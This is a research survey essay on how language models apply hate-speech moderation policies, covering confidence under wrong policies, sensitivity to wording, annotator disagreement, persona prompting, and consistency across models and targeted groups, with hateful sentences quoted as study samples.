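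An "error" in this experiment is a disagreement with a dataset's human label. Some of those labels are probably wrong, so a model that confidently keeps its answer may sometimes be right. Casanova and colleagues repeated the test on a dataset designed to reduce one known bias in such labels, and the rescue rate was still below 40% for every model. Mislabelling is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, but the repeated test doesn't show how many of the persistent errors were real.

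### Confidence under the wrong policy

The researchers also gave the models definitions borrowed from other datasets. One borrowed definition of hate speech changed 23.1% of labels, so the models did not simply ignore definitions. They flagged 7 to 12 percentage points too few texts under narrow definitions, which require an attack on a group, and 9 to 13 points too many under the broadest ones, which cover rude or discouraging remarks in general. On comments from Fox News, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the borrowed definition.

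So a definition can greatly change how many texts a model flags, but it seems to have less effect on how the model ranks them. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen violating text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted one, was 0.868 without a definition, 0.864 with the right one and 0.849 with wrong ones. Perhaps the model's own concept of hate speech determines the ranking and the definition moves the cut-off. But the wrong definitions all described some kind of abuse, so they might have produced similar rankings even in a model with no concept of its own.

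Stated confidence hardly changed, averaging 87.0% without a definition, 88.1% with the right one, and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. This is expected, because the score reflects how well a text fits the definition in the prompt, and the model cannot detect whether the company meant to use that definition.

The result matters to any company that lets a model decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to human reviewers. Suppose a platform decides to protect migrants from insults, but someone leaves the old policy in the prompt. The model labels "Migrants are stupid" as permitted with 90% confidence, and reviewers never see the post because they only get those below 80%. The posts they do get are ambiguous under the old policy, and the scores don't show that the policy is out of date. Reviewers also miss confident errors made under the right policy. Sending them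 a random sample of confident decisions would help with both problems.

Reiter and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how consistent it is with itself. For hate-speech labels, the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement was less than 10 percentage points when they compared the model's label with one from another run, but about 16 points when they compared it with an individual human's label. Showing tweets in batches of six also lowered the models' confidence about offensive language by 6.6 points, so a threshold chosen for single posts might not work for batches.

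A model's confidence can still be useful when the policy is right. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two systems, Jev and Laya, that accept written rules and return a choice and a probability instead of prose. Jev's confidence was good enough to help choose cases for human review in several settings, although it didn't consistently match how often Jev was right. Laya's confidence was less useful for finding errors.

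### Instructions that rank above the policy

Besides the model's training, a moderation policy may compete with instructions from the model's developer, the company whose product it runs in, and the person using it. Developers train models to prioritise the higher-ranking instructions when these conflict. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a moderation policy therefore works only as far as it is compatible with the layers above it. They say that someone who thinks they are writing hard rules is "adding one instruction to a possibly unaligned hierarchy".

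A forum for gay men might allow members to use a slur about themselves. If the model's developer has instructed it to treat that slur as abuse, the forum's moderators could rewrite their rule repeatedly without getting the labels they want. They may not be able to read the developer's instructions, so they wouldn't know why. If the developer changed those instructions, the forum's labels could also change while its policy stayed the same.

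Neumann and colleagues are also concerned more broadly about who governs a community. Volunteer moderators learn from difficult cases and revise their rules as the community changes. They can also answer for their decisions, which a model cannot do. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people in moderation. Their paper is a short argument with no experiment, and it documents no case in which a developer's instruction overrode a hate-speech policy. Such conflicts are probably more common for communities with unusual rules than for large platforms. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can write the top layer of instructions itself, but it can't as easily remove what the model learned in training.

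Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested models on reclaimed slurs like the one in this forum, using 300 posts that members of the affected groups had labelled. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use made GPT-4o and Gemma 2 more accurate but Llama 3 and WildChat less accurate. The definitions had a more uniform effect on the models' explanations, which started to repeat the definitions' vocabulary whatever the label was. "Reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. An auditor who read these explanations could easily conclude that the models were applying the definitions well.

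ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, doesn't write explanations. Telling it that reclaimed language is not a violation lowered the average violation probability it gave reclaimed uses by 0.13, but also lowered the average for derogatory uses by 0.06. The instruction therefore worked partly by making the model more lenient overall.

### Small changes in wording

A model that applied only the meaning of a policy would give the same labels however the policy was worded. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports tests of several small models from 2024 in which researchers paraphrased the policy or swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of texts, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless ones with the original prompt, 49% with the paraphrase and 33% with the letters swapped. On another set, Gemma 2 9B went from flagging too much to missing 46% of violations when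 the letters were swapped. Qwen 2.5 7B was steadier. The tests covered safety in general, not hate speech specifically.

Even the order of a policy's rules can change a model's verdicts. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, shuffled the rules in a policy. This lowered the accuracy of DynaGuard, a model trained to apply custom policies, from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy when it reasoned before answering, but about one verdict in ten still depended on the order.

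More detailed definitions may reduce some of this variation. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), models' answers generally differed less between definitions as the definitions became more informative. They differed more when the definitions differed in content, for example when one included exceptions and the other covered implied hate. This is roughly how a model should behave if it is using the definition it was given.

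Sensitivity to wording makes labels less consistent, but it isn't direct evidence that a model applies its own concept of hate speech. A model with a very strong concept of its own would barely respond to the prompt. A better test compares how the labels change when only the wording changes with how they change when the rule itself changes.

### Newer models and more training

The findings of Casanova and colleagues may not apply to newer models, since the models they tested date from between 2023 and early 2025. They also tested prompting, and further training on varied policies, as with CoPE, might succeed where prompting fails.

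In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of rewording a definition and replacing it on three newer models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model labelled 600 randomly chosen online comments under four published definitions of hate speech. Replacing one definition with another changed 2.9% to 5.0% of labels on average, depending on the model, while paraphrasing a definition changed 1.4% to 2.2%. The content of the definition therefore had a small effect beyond that of its wording. For definitions of protest, replacement changed 39.5% to 47.1% of labels and paraphrasing changed 5.6% to 12.0%.

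Mamaev and colleagues suggest that a model probably relies on its own concept when changing the definition has little more effect than paraphrasing it. That would fit the hate-speech result, but the result could also arise because most of the comments were harmless under any of the definitions. No model labelled more than 3.3% of them hateful. The definition made a large difference to the small number flagged. Gemma flagged about 2 of the 600 comments under one definition and 17 under another. A test with more borderline comments could separate the two explanations.

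The protest results show that these models can follow a precise rule. When a definition required at least 50 participants, all three models excluded a protest by about a dozen people that they had included under a looser definition. Definitions of hate speech tend to differ in vaguer ways, such as whether a text has to "humiliate" a group or merely "demean" it, so a concept learned in training has more room to influence the label. On HateCheck, Wang and Song likewise found that adding a definition did not close the gap for women.

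*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger models can apply rules that don't match anything they learned in training. The researchers gave the models conversations between a user and a chatbot, along with a policy, and asked which rules the conversation violated. GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when the policy added exceptions and conditions. Its score fell to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policies around invented concepts.

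The decline is weaker evidence than it seems that models depend on familiar concepts, because the policies also got longer as they got harder, averaging about 16, 29 and 33 rules. If mistakes on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's results would correspond to getting about 96%, 96% and 94% of individual rules right. On this estimate, exceptions did not make the model worse at judging each rule, while unfamiliar concepts raised its per-rule error rate from about 4% to 6%. One of its typical mistakes was to treat a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed. Platforms need models to avoid this mistake when users repeat hateful words to condemn them.

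Li and colleagues tested whether training on policies solves the problem. They took texts that violated a policy and removed only the rule they violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard did so in only 36%, despite its training on policies. Such training can therefore make a model less responsive to which rules are in force, although Li and colleagues expect training with more varied policies to help.

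This doesn't mean the models were applying their own idea of what is unsafe. When the researchers removed the entire policy, the models called almost everything safe. Any list of rules on a related subject may bias them towards reporting a violation. The rules also concerned chatbot safety in general, and models may have a firmer concept of hate speech than of many things these rules prohibited. A company can test its own policy in the same way by deleting one group from the protected list and checking whether the model still flags insults to that group.

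## The case that there is no single correct label to be consistent with

A third view is that a post need not have a single correct label, whether models follow a policy or their own idea of hate speech. It treats hate speech as a contested concept, like fairness or obscenity, so people who understand the term and have read the same post can still disagree about whether it applies. On this view, a model that gives the migrant post the same label a thousand times has only repeated one group's reading of it.

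There is good evidence that people disagree about these labels. It is harder to show that they disagree because of their values rather than because of carelessness or vague instructions.

### How far people agree

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) is an early, small study from the European refugee crisis. The team collected 541 German tweets from early 2016, using hashtags that people often used to insult refugees or Muslims. Two of six researchers labelled each tweet. Although the researchers knew the published definitions, their agreement was 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but works for any number of labellers. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable.

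The team then showed 20 tweets to 56 people. Twitter's definition of hateful conduct appeared above every tweet for 25 of them, and the other 31 saw no definition. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it. But people who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't.

In the same experiment, Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that called each tweet hate speech, and the correlation between the two groups' shares was 0.895. Individual judgements were hard to predict, but the two small groups largely agreed about which tweets were worse. This suggests that the degree of disagreement about a post may be fairly stable, though twenty tweets is a very small sample.

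Agreement isn't always this low. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a paper on cultural bias in hate-speech datasets, lists German data on offensive statements for which two experts reached kappas between 0.68 and 0.78. Ross and colleagues concluded that labellers need clearer definitions and more detailed instructions, a view that supporters of written policies would share.

### Disagreement that follows beliefs

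Disagreement between labellers is not only noise, because it depends partly on what they believe. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and measured their attitudes with questionnaires. Some of the posts were anti-Black, such as one whose writer disliked Black doctors and called this a preference. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they tended to find these posts. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. For political conservatism, the correlation was −0.44. Conservatives were also more likely to find harmless posts in African American English offensive, so they were not simply more tolerant.

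A second study had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six people per post, which is closer to how researchers usually build datasets. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings for anti-Black posts, but political leaning no longer had a significant effect. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for opinions and gave no definition of toxicity, so their results show that people disagree about what is toxic, but not whether the same people would apply Meta's standard differently.

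Members of the targeted group also disagree about the correct label. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women judge posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed. Six to nine annotators judged the 100 posts for each slur. Agreement (alpha) never exceeded 0.33 on any question. When annotators assumed the author belonged to the group, alpha for whether to report the post as hate speech was between 0.17 and 0.20. One post mentioned wanting a "lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another found nonsensical.

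Some of this disagreement has causes other than conflicting values. The annotators had no training, and some posts used the word in an unrelated sense, such as for an actual dog. The sample was also small and came from networks of AI researchers. But the results do show that people who share an identity can label the same post differently.

### Whose judgements count

If people disagree, the labels depend on who is asked. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used ratings that 16,221 Americans gave to 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comments, the probability of wanting removal was 33% for women and 30% for men. Among racial groups, Asian respondents were the most likely to want removal, at 39%, and white respondents were the least likely.

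Because these differences look small, Chen and Lee simulated their effect on a platform. They drew a team of 20 respondents and let one randomly chosen member who had rated a comment decide whether it stayed up. They then calculated how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group in all four of the more realistic teams, including one that matched the US population.

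Some of this may be an artefact of small samples: if only a few people rated a comment, the respondent who removed it might also be one of the few whose ratings represent their group. The respondents were also giving their own opinions, not applying a policy. Still, a company that trains or tests a model on labels like these builds the labellers' mixture of standards into the model, and perfect consistency would only mean that the model applies this mixture reliably.

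### What political opponents disagree about

*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) separates three reasons why Democrats and Republicans might disagree about removing a post. They might disagree about whether it is true, they might want to keep falsehoods that help their own party ("party promotion"), or they might differ in how much they want platforms to remove in general (a "preference gap").

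In 2021 Appel and colleagues showed 1,120 partisans false headlines, along with a note saying that fact-checkers had found them false. Democrats wanted to remove a headline 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. The gap remained among people who accepted that the headlines were false. Democrats were also more lenient towards headlines that suited their side, wanting to remove 64% of those and 75% of the others. Republicans were no more lenient towards headlines that suited theirs. Appel and colleagues therefore found mostly a preference gap, with some party promotion among Democrats.

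That experiment concerned misinformation, which may divide the parties differently from hate speech. Holocaust denial is closer, since many platforms treat it as hate speech. Of the four topics in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, it was the only one on which supporters of both parties had similar factual beliefs. They still differed by about 30% in their willingness to remove it, according to Appel and colleagues' summary of that study.

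Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, found that Democrats and Republicans substantially agreed about which hate speech to censor, although partisans wrongly believed that they disagreed. The study followed the violence in Israel that began in 2023, which had set off antisemitic and anti-Palestinian speech in the United States. It tested whether Democrats mainly want to censor attacks on marginalised groups and Republicans attacks on white people.

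Both findings could be true. Solomon and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a case and measure how much each one affects people's choices. Two parties can weigh the features similarly even if one wants to remove far more posts. Partisans would then largely agree on which posts are worse but disagree about where to draw the line, which would also fit the two crowds in the German experiment. This would weaken the claim that hate speech has no shared meaning, but borderline posts would still have no agreed label.

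### Giving a model a viewpoint

Researchers can produce similar disagreements within one model by telling it to judge as a particular kind of person would, which is called persona prompting. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) did this with six open models, three of which could also read images.

They started with 200,000 short, computer-generated descriptions of people from a collection called PersonaHub. Each model took the Political Compass Test as each of these people. The test has 62 statements and gives two coordinates, x for economic views (left to right) and y for social views (libertarian to authoritarian). For each model, the researchers then chose the 100 personas in each of the four corners with the highest score on this formula:

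S = 0.6 × E + 0.4 × (1 − A)

E is the persona's distance from the centre, √(x² + y²), and A is its distance from the diagonal through that corner, each divided by its largest value in the same quadrant. If those largest values are 10 and 5, a persona at (−6, −8) is 10 from the centre and about 1.4 from the diagonal, so E is 1, A is 0.28 and S is about 0.89. The formula gives higher scores to personas that are extreme on both axes. For a separate test on political abuse, the researchers chose the 200 personas furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the right.

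Many of these descriptions barely mention politics. The libertarian left included a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball, and the authoritarian left a traditionalist school principal. Their positions on the compass therefore reflect each model's guesses about such people.

The moderation prompt told the model to reflect the persona's likely values and biases and decide whether that person would consider the text hate speech. It referred to "specific guidelines" but did not include any.

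On 10,000 texts, some of them attacking groups such as women, Muslims or Black people, personas hardly changed accuracy. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 78.0% without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. The other two text models improved by about one point or less. (One image-reading model did get noticeably worse on memes, falling from 63.8% to 57.3%.) The published rates for Llama 70B show why its accuracy was so stable:

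| Persona's corner | Texts flagged | Correctly | Wrongly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 3,150 | about 1,610 | about 1,540 | 78.9% |
| Libertarian left | 3,670 | about 1,820 | about 1,850 | 77.9% |

With libertarian-left personas, the model flagged about 520 more texts. Roughly 210 of these flags were correct and 310 were wrong, so accuracy changed by only one point. A company that monitored only accuracy would see little sign that the model was flagging about a sixth more of its users' posts.

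The political test used 688 Reddit posts attacking groups such as communists, liberals or Republicans, all of which the dataset labels as hateful. This table gives the share flagged for two of the groups:

| Model | Group attacked | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Left-wingers | 48.4% | 35.1% |
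| Qwen 2.5 32B | Right-wingers | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

The small Llama model flagged more of everything when judging as a left-wing persona. The two larger models flagged more attacks on the left with left-wing personas and more attacks on the right with right-wing ones. This pattern held for all seven political groups in the data. For Llama 70B, average agreement (kappa) on these posts was 0.58 between personas on the same side and 0.41 between personas on opposite sides.

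Civelli and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size, because larger models are better at adopting a persona. That is plausible, but only two of the three text models belong to the same family. The researchers also prompted the models to be biased, so the experiment doesn't show that these models are partisan without a persona. In IT Brief Australia's *Queensland study finds ideological bias in AI moderation* (2026), the team calls for neutral arbiters to oversee high-stakes moderation. If hate speech is a contested concept, though, it isn't obvious who would count as neutral.

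Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found modest effects in a similar test. Eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models judged 13,320 texts, half of them hateful, with no persona, a centrist persona, or one from each corner of the political compass. They also varied the prompt's wording 300 times per model and persona type. Personas accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the average probability of "hate", on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that model size and the group attacked matter more, but they measured the differences between groups on another scale, so the comparison is loose.

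This result is compatible with the earlier one. Civelli and colleagues also found only small shifts on general hate speech, and their large shifts appeared on attacks against political groups. Debevc and colleagues did not include such attacks, and they averaged over all the groups attacked. If a persona makes a model stricter about one group and more lenient about another, that average can stay the same.

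How much a persona matters also depends on the model and on how the prompt describes the person. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, Pihulski and Kocoń (2025) had models play four detailed characters and judge 297 tweets about the 2020 US election. With DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, the correlation between the far-right and progressive characters' labels was between −0.37 and 0.01. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning first, gave much more similar labels across characters. But the character descriptions included part of the answer. The moderate conservative's profile, for example, said she might find vulgar or conspiratorial tweets offensive.

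### Reporting the spread of judgements

A system could report that 60% of labellers think the migrant post breaks the rule, instead of forcing each post into a single label. Ross and colleagues suggested collecting several labels per tweet and averaging them, or training a system to predict how hateful a text is. They noted that averaging doesn't make the original labels more reliable.

A tester can compare a model's probability with the share of people who would flag the post. If four of six annotators would report it (0.67) and the model gives 0.90, the difference is 0.23. Chance and colleagues averaged this difference over their posts for Google's Perspective tool. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to annotators' judgements when the annotators assumed that the author was not Black (an average difference of 0.14) than when they assumed that the author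 was Black (0.42). Perspective receives only the text, so its one score can't match both sets of judgements.

This approach needs many annotators. If opinion on a post is evenly split, the 95% margin of error with six annotators is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6), or about 40 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes around 96 annotators per post. Running one model ten times can't replace them, because that measures the model's randomness.

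A panel of personas would be cheap, but it may not match real people. Pihulski and Kocoń did not compare their personas' labels with the human labels in their dataset. When Debevc and colleagues had eight models take the political test as an authoritarian left-winger, seven gave authoritarian answers to at most half of the social questions. A simulated panel could therefore misrepresent a whole group without anyone noticing.

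The main drawback of this approach is that it doesn't produce a decision. A platform still has to remove the post or leave it up, so someone has to choose a cut-off and decide whose opinions count towards the percentage. Majority voting is one way to decide, but it can protect minorities less than other users. When Chen and Lee had five simulated moderators vote on each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual users remained less protected than others until they made up about 70% of the pool. Users would also struggle to know in advance what they were allowed to say. And a result of 60% might mean that people have different values, or just that four in ten misread the post.

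### Holding the model to one text

The alternative is to ask only whether a post breaks a particular written policy, not whether it is hateful. People can then argue about values when they write the policy, and labellers can apply it without agreeing with it. This helps with the Reddit posts about political groups. Political affiliation is not on Meta's list of protected characteristics, so abuse aimed at Republicans or communists as such does not violate its hate-speech standard. A labeller who finds the abuse hateful can still label it as non-violating, and so could a model with any persona.

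Most of the disagreement described above is weak evidence against this approach, because Sap, Chen, Chance and their colleagues asked people for their opinions. Ross and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence, because showing people Twitter's definition did not make them agree. But that definition was only two sentences long, and the participants had not been trained to apply it.

Researchers who apply a fixed policy give up the claim to say what hate speech is. If a model applying Meta's standard flags 5% of a party's statements, then 5% broke Meta's rule, according to the model. Under another company's rule, the figure might be 2% or 10%. Anyone who thinks Meta should protect migrants from insults has no reason to accept the 5% figure as a measure of hate speech.

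A written policy doesn't remove all disagreement either. The Oversight Board's members had the policy in front of them and still split over the video of the Scottish councillor. Persona prompting could help find the passages that still divide people. A tester would put the full policy in the prompt, add a left-wing persona and then a right-wing one, and tell the model to apply the policy whatever the persona thinks of it. If a post's label changes with the persona, either the model is not following the policy or the policy leaves room for a viewpoint. People trained on the policy could then label those posts. If they agree, the model is misapplying the policy. If they split, the policy needs another sentence or the auditor should report the split.

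## Does one standard hold across models and across the groups attacked?

A company that writes one policy wants it applied consistently across models and across the groups that posts attack. Researchers can test consistency across models by sending the same sentence to several of them, and consistency across groups by changing only the group named in the sentence. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) did both in *Model-Dependent Moderation*.

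### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

Fasching and Lelkes, of the University of Pennsylvania, assembled sentences from four parts: "all" or "some", a group, a hateful phrase and, usually, a line of incitement. One combination is "All immigrants are ruining our country", and a longer one adds "and they need to be wiped out". The 125 groups included women, Muslims and refugees, but also Republicans, Ivy League students and members of the Ku Klux Klan, and some of the names were slurs. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so harsher wording about one group can't explain a difference in scores. They used about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences to check for false alarms.

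Three of the seven systems were dedicated moderation services, from OpenAI, Mistral and Google's Jigsaw unit (Perspective). The other four were general models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The researchers prompted the general models for a yes-or-no label and a rating from 1 to 10, then converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. They left any policy or definition out of the prompt because they wanted to see how each model would label hate speech without one.

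Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Part of that gap arises because the services' scores measure confidence that a text is hateful, whereas the general models rated how hateful it is. A mildly hateful sentence can therefore get a high confidence score and a low hatefulness rating. A good system should also give these sentences a wide spread of scores, because they range from "too sensitive" to calls for extermination, but Fasching and Lelkes treat a wide spread within one system as a sign of inconsistency. Mistral's service had the narrowest spread because it gave almost everything a score near the maximum.

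The seven systems often scored the same group differently. Their average scores for "woke people" ranged from 0.417 (OpenAI's service) to 0.943 (Mistral's service), and for Christians from 0.588 to 0.970. The standard deviation of the seven averages was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Scores varied least for groups defined by sexual orientation, gender or race, and most for groups defined by education or a shared interest.

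A policy would require some of this variation. OpenAI's service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814, about twice its average for those about woke people. The service's definition of hate, quoted by Chance and Chang, lists religion but not political views, so the service may have been following its own rule. Mistral's service gave the two groups nearly the same scores. The experiment didn't use a common policy, so it's impossible to tell whether the two services differ in how they rate the sentences or in which groups they protect.

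The choice between "all" and "some" raises the same problem. Under Meta's clause about half of a group, "Some immigrants are animals" might stay up, while "All immigrants are animals" would come down. Fasching and Lelkes used one of these words in every sentence but did not publish separate results for each.

### A decision boundary that moves with the group

Fasching and Lelkes inferred fixed thresholds of 0.40 for OpenAI's service and 0.629 for Mistral's, regardless of the group. General models have no built-in threshold. For these, the researchers fitted a separate curve for each group, relating the score s to the probability of a flag:

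P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·s))

The decision boundary is the score at which this probability is 50%, which equals −a/b. Suppose b is 10 for two groups, but a is −4 for the first and −5 for the second. The boundaries are then 0.4 and 0.5. A sentence that scores 0.45 has a 62% chance of being flagged if it attacks the first group and a 38% chance if it attacks the second.

Mistral Large's boundaries were similar, at around 0.4 for Christians and woke people and 0.5 for Asians. Its boundary for anti-Black slurs was above 0.6, but it often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so that figure rests on incomplete data. Claude and GPT-4o had a boundary of effectively zero for the most severe anti-Black slur, because they flagged nearly every sentence that contained it.

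The shifts are weaker evidence of a double standard than they seem. The prompt called for the label before the rating, so the rating can't have produced the label. The boundary only describes how the two answers are related. The rating also had just ten steps, so the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 is about one step. A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, as Fasching and Lelkes point out, because a service can still score the same sentence lower when it concerns a different group.

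### Slurs in friendly sentences

Some of the widest disagreements concerned sentences like "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was anti-Black, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. The systems also disagreed about praise for extremists that contained no slur. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. Some systems' scores apparently depended on the word or the group, and others' on the sentiment of the whole sentence.

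Either reaction could be correct under some policy, and a policy author could settle each point in a sentence. Meta's ban on slurs would support Claude's scores for most of these sentences, while a policy that bans only expressions of hatred would support OpenAI's. Praise for the Klan doesn't attack anyone because of a protected characteristic, so a platform that wants to remove it probably needs a different rule.

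The study has no human labels for checking which system was right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the systems with human judgements. Companies have since replaced the general models with newer ones, and Chance and Chang report that Perspective has been deprecated, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

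### Newer models with a longer rule

In a preliminary test, Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts, some with definitions, on 1,000 sentences. Each general model's labels stayed almost the same across prompts (an alpha above 0.9), while the models still disagreed with each other. This would fit the view that models apply their own concept of hate speech. But the paper doesn't show how much the definitions differed, and if they all expressed the same idea, each model's labels should have stayed the same anyway.

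In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), Berlin and Swanda of Cisco replaced a paragraph-long definition of hate speech with what they call a constitution, a document that sets out required elements, exclusions, borderline cases and worked examples. They tested both versions with newer models on real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a conversation contained hate speech in 12.1 of every 1,000 cases with the short definition and 1.9 with the constitution. Gemini 3.1 Pro already agreed closely with Opus, and their disagreements fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, a change within the margin of error.

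The drop for GPT-5.4 is large, but a stricter definition also leaves fewer conversations to disagree about. Berlin and Swanda compared three frontier models with three human annotators who had the same constitution. The models disagreed among themselves about whether a user had hateful intent in 13.5 cases per 1,000, and the humans did so in 23.0. In a sample of 392 conversations, that is roughly five conversations for the models and nine for the humans.

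When the frontier models still disagreed under the constitutions, they mostly cited different provisions of the same document. In more than 20 cases, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exclusion for educational material. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed over Bluesky's policy in the same way, although Majumdar and colleagues measured a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78 between them even on the posts that caused the most trouble. So a longer policy can bring models closer together, but it also creates more cases where two clauses apply at once. Neither experiment shows whether the models treated every group alike.

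### Changing only the group

Wang and Song tested this directly on HateCheck, the suite of short test sentences. They used the 421 templates (325 hateful, 96 harmless) that exist in identical form for seven groups. Their requirement, measurement invariance, matters when someone compares totals between groups. Suppose 100 posts attack women and 100 attack Muslims, and a model detects 90 of the first and 98 of the second. A researcher could wrongly conclude from those totals that women receive less abuse than Muslims.

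An ordinary error rate can mislead here, because a test may contain harder sentences about one group than about another. Wang and Song therefore compared each group only with the other six on the same template:

Δ_g = (1/T) × Σ_t [ e_tg − (1/6) × Σ_(h≠g) e_th ]

T is the number of templates, and e_tg is 1 if the model mislabels template t for group g and 0 otherwise. The last sum adds the errors for the other six groups. Hy4 Preview labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as non-hateful, but labelled the same sentence about each of the other groups as hateful. This template contributes 1 − 0/6 = 1 for women and 0 − 1/6, or about −0.17, for each other group. A template that the model mislabels for all seven groups contributes 1 − 6/6 = 0 for each, so wording that is difficult whichever group it targets has no effect.

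The average over the hateful templates is the excess miss rate, shown here in percentage points:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Templates with a flip | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.2 |

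A flip means that the label was not the same for all seven groups. Hy4's gap of 8.3 points means it missed about 27 more templates for women than for the other groups on average. MiniMax had the fewest flips but the lowest accuracy in the table, so a company choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected the model that treated groups most evenly.

The formula understates Hy4's gap for immigrants because the comparison groups include women, and Hy4 also often missed attacks on women. The figures imply a gap of about 4.4 points between immigrants and the remaining five groups.

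The size of these gaps is uncertain. Nine of Hy4's 32 misses about women were misspelled versions of hateful statements, and Hy4 tended to miss a statement and its misspelling together. There were therefore fewer than 32 separate failures, and the published confidence interval for women (5.4 to 11.2 points) is probably too narrow. All four models came from Chinese providers, so the results don't show how current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would do.

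Wang and Song compare the gap with the one that Röttger and colleagues found in older classifiers, and conclude that the weakness is structural. The older results point more towards training data as the cause. Röttger and colleagues trained two classifiers of the same design on different collections of tweets. One scored 35% on women, while the other scored 52% on women and did worst on disabled people, at 37%. Perspective scored about 80% for every group. MiniMax also had no clear gap for women in the newer test, so a developer can evidently avoid it.

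### Hatred recast as personal dislike

Each model also output a short reason for its label. Hy4's reason for the sentence about women was "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". For the same words about trans people, it was "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group". Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the statement about women but caught it for other groups, and in 9 of the 16 such templates for DeepSeek.

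The counts of reasons come from searches for fixed word patterns. One pattern matches hostility "toward" an individual, a person or a woman, but no other group, so it may detect personal framing more readily in reasons about women. Stated reasons are weak evidence in any case, so the difference in the labels themselves matters more.

Some of the misses are defensible. "Woman" is an everyday way to refer to someone, so "I really am just going to murder that woman" doesn't necessarily express hatred of women. "That trans person" draws attention to a trait that the speaker could have left out. The swap assumes that group names are interchangeable, and in sentences like this one they may not be. But this doesn't justify Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening."

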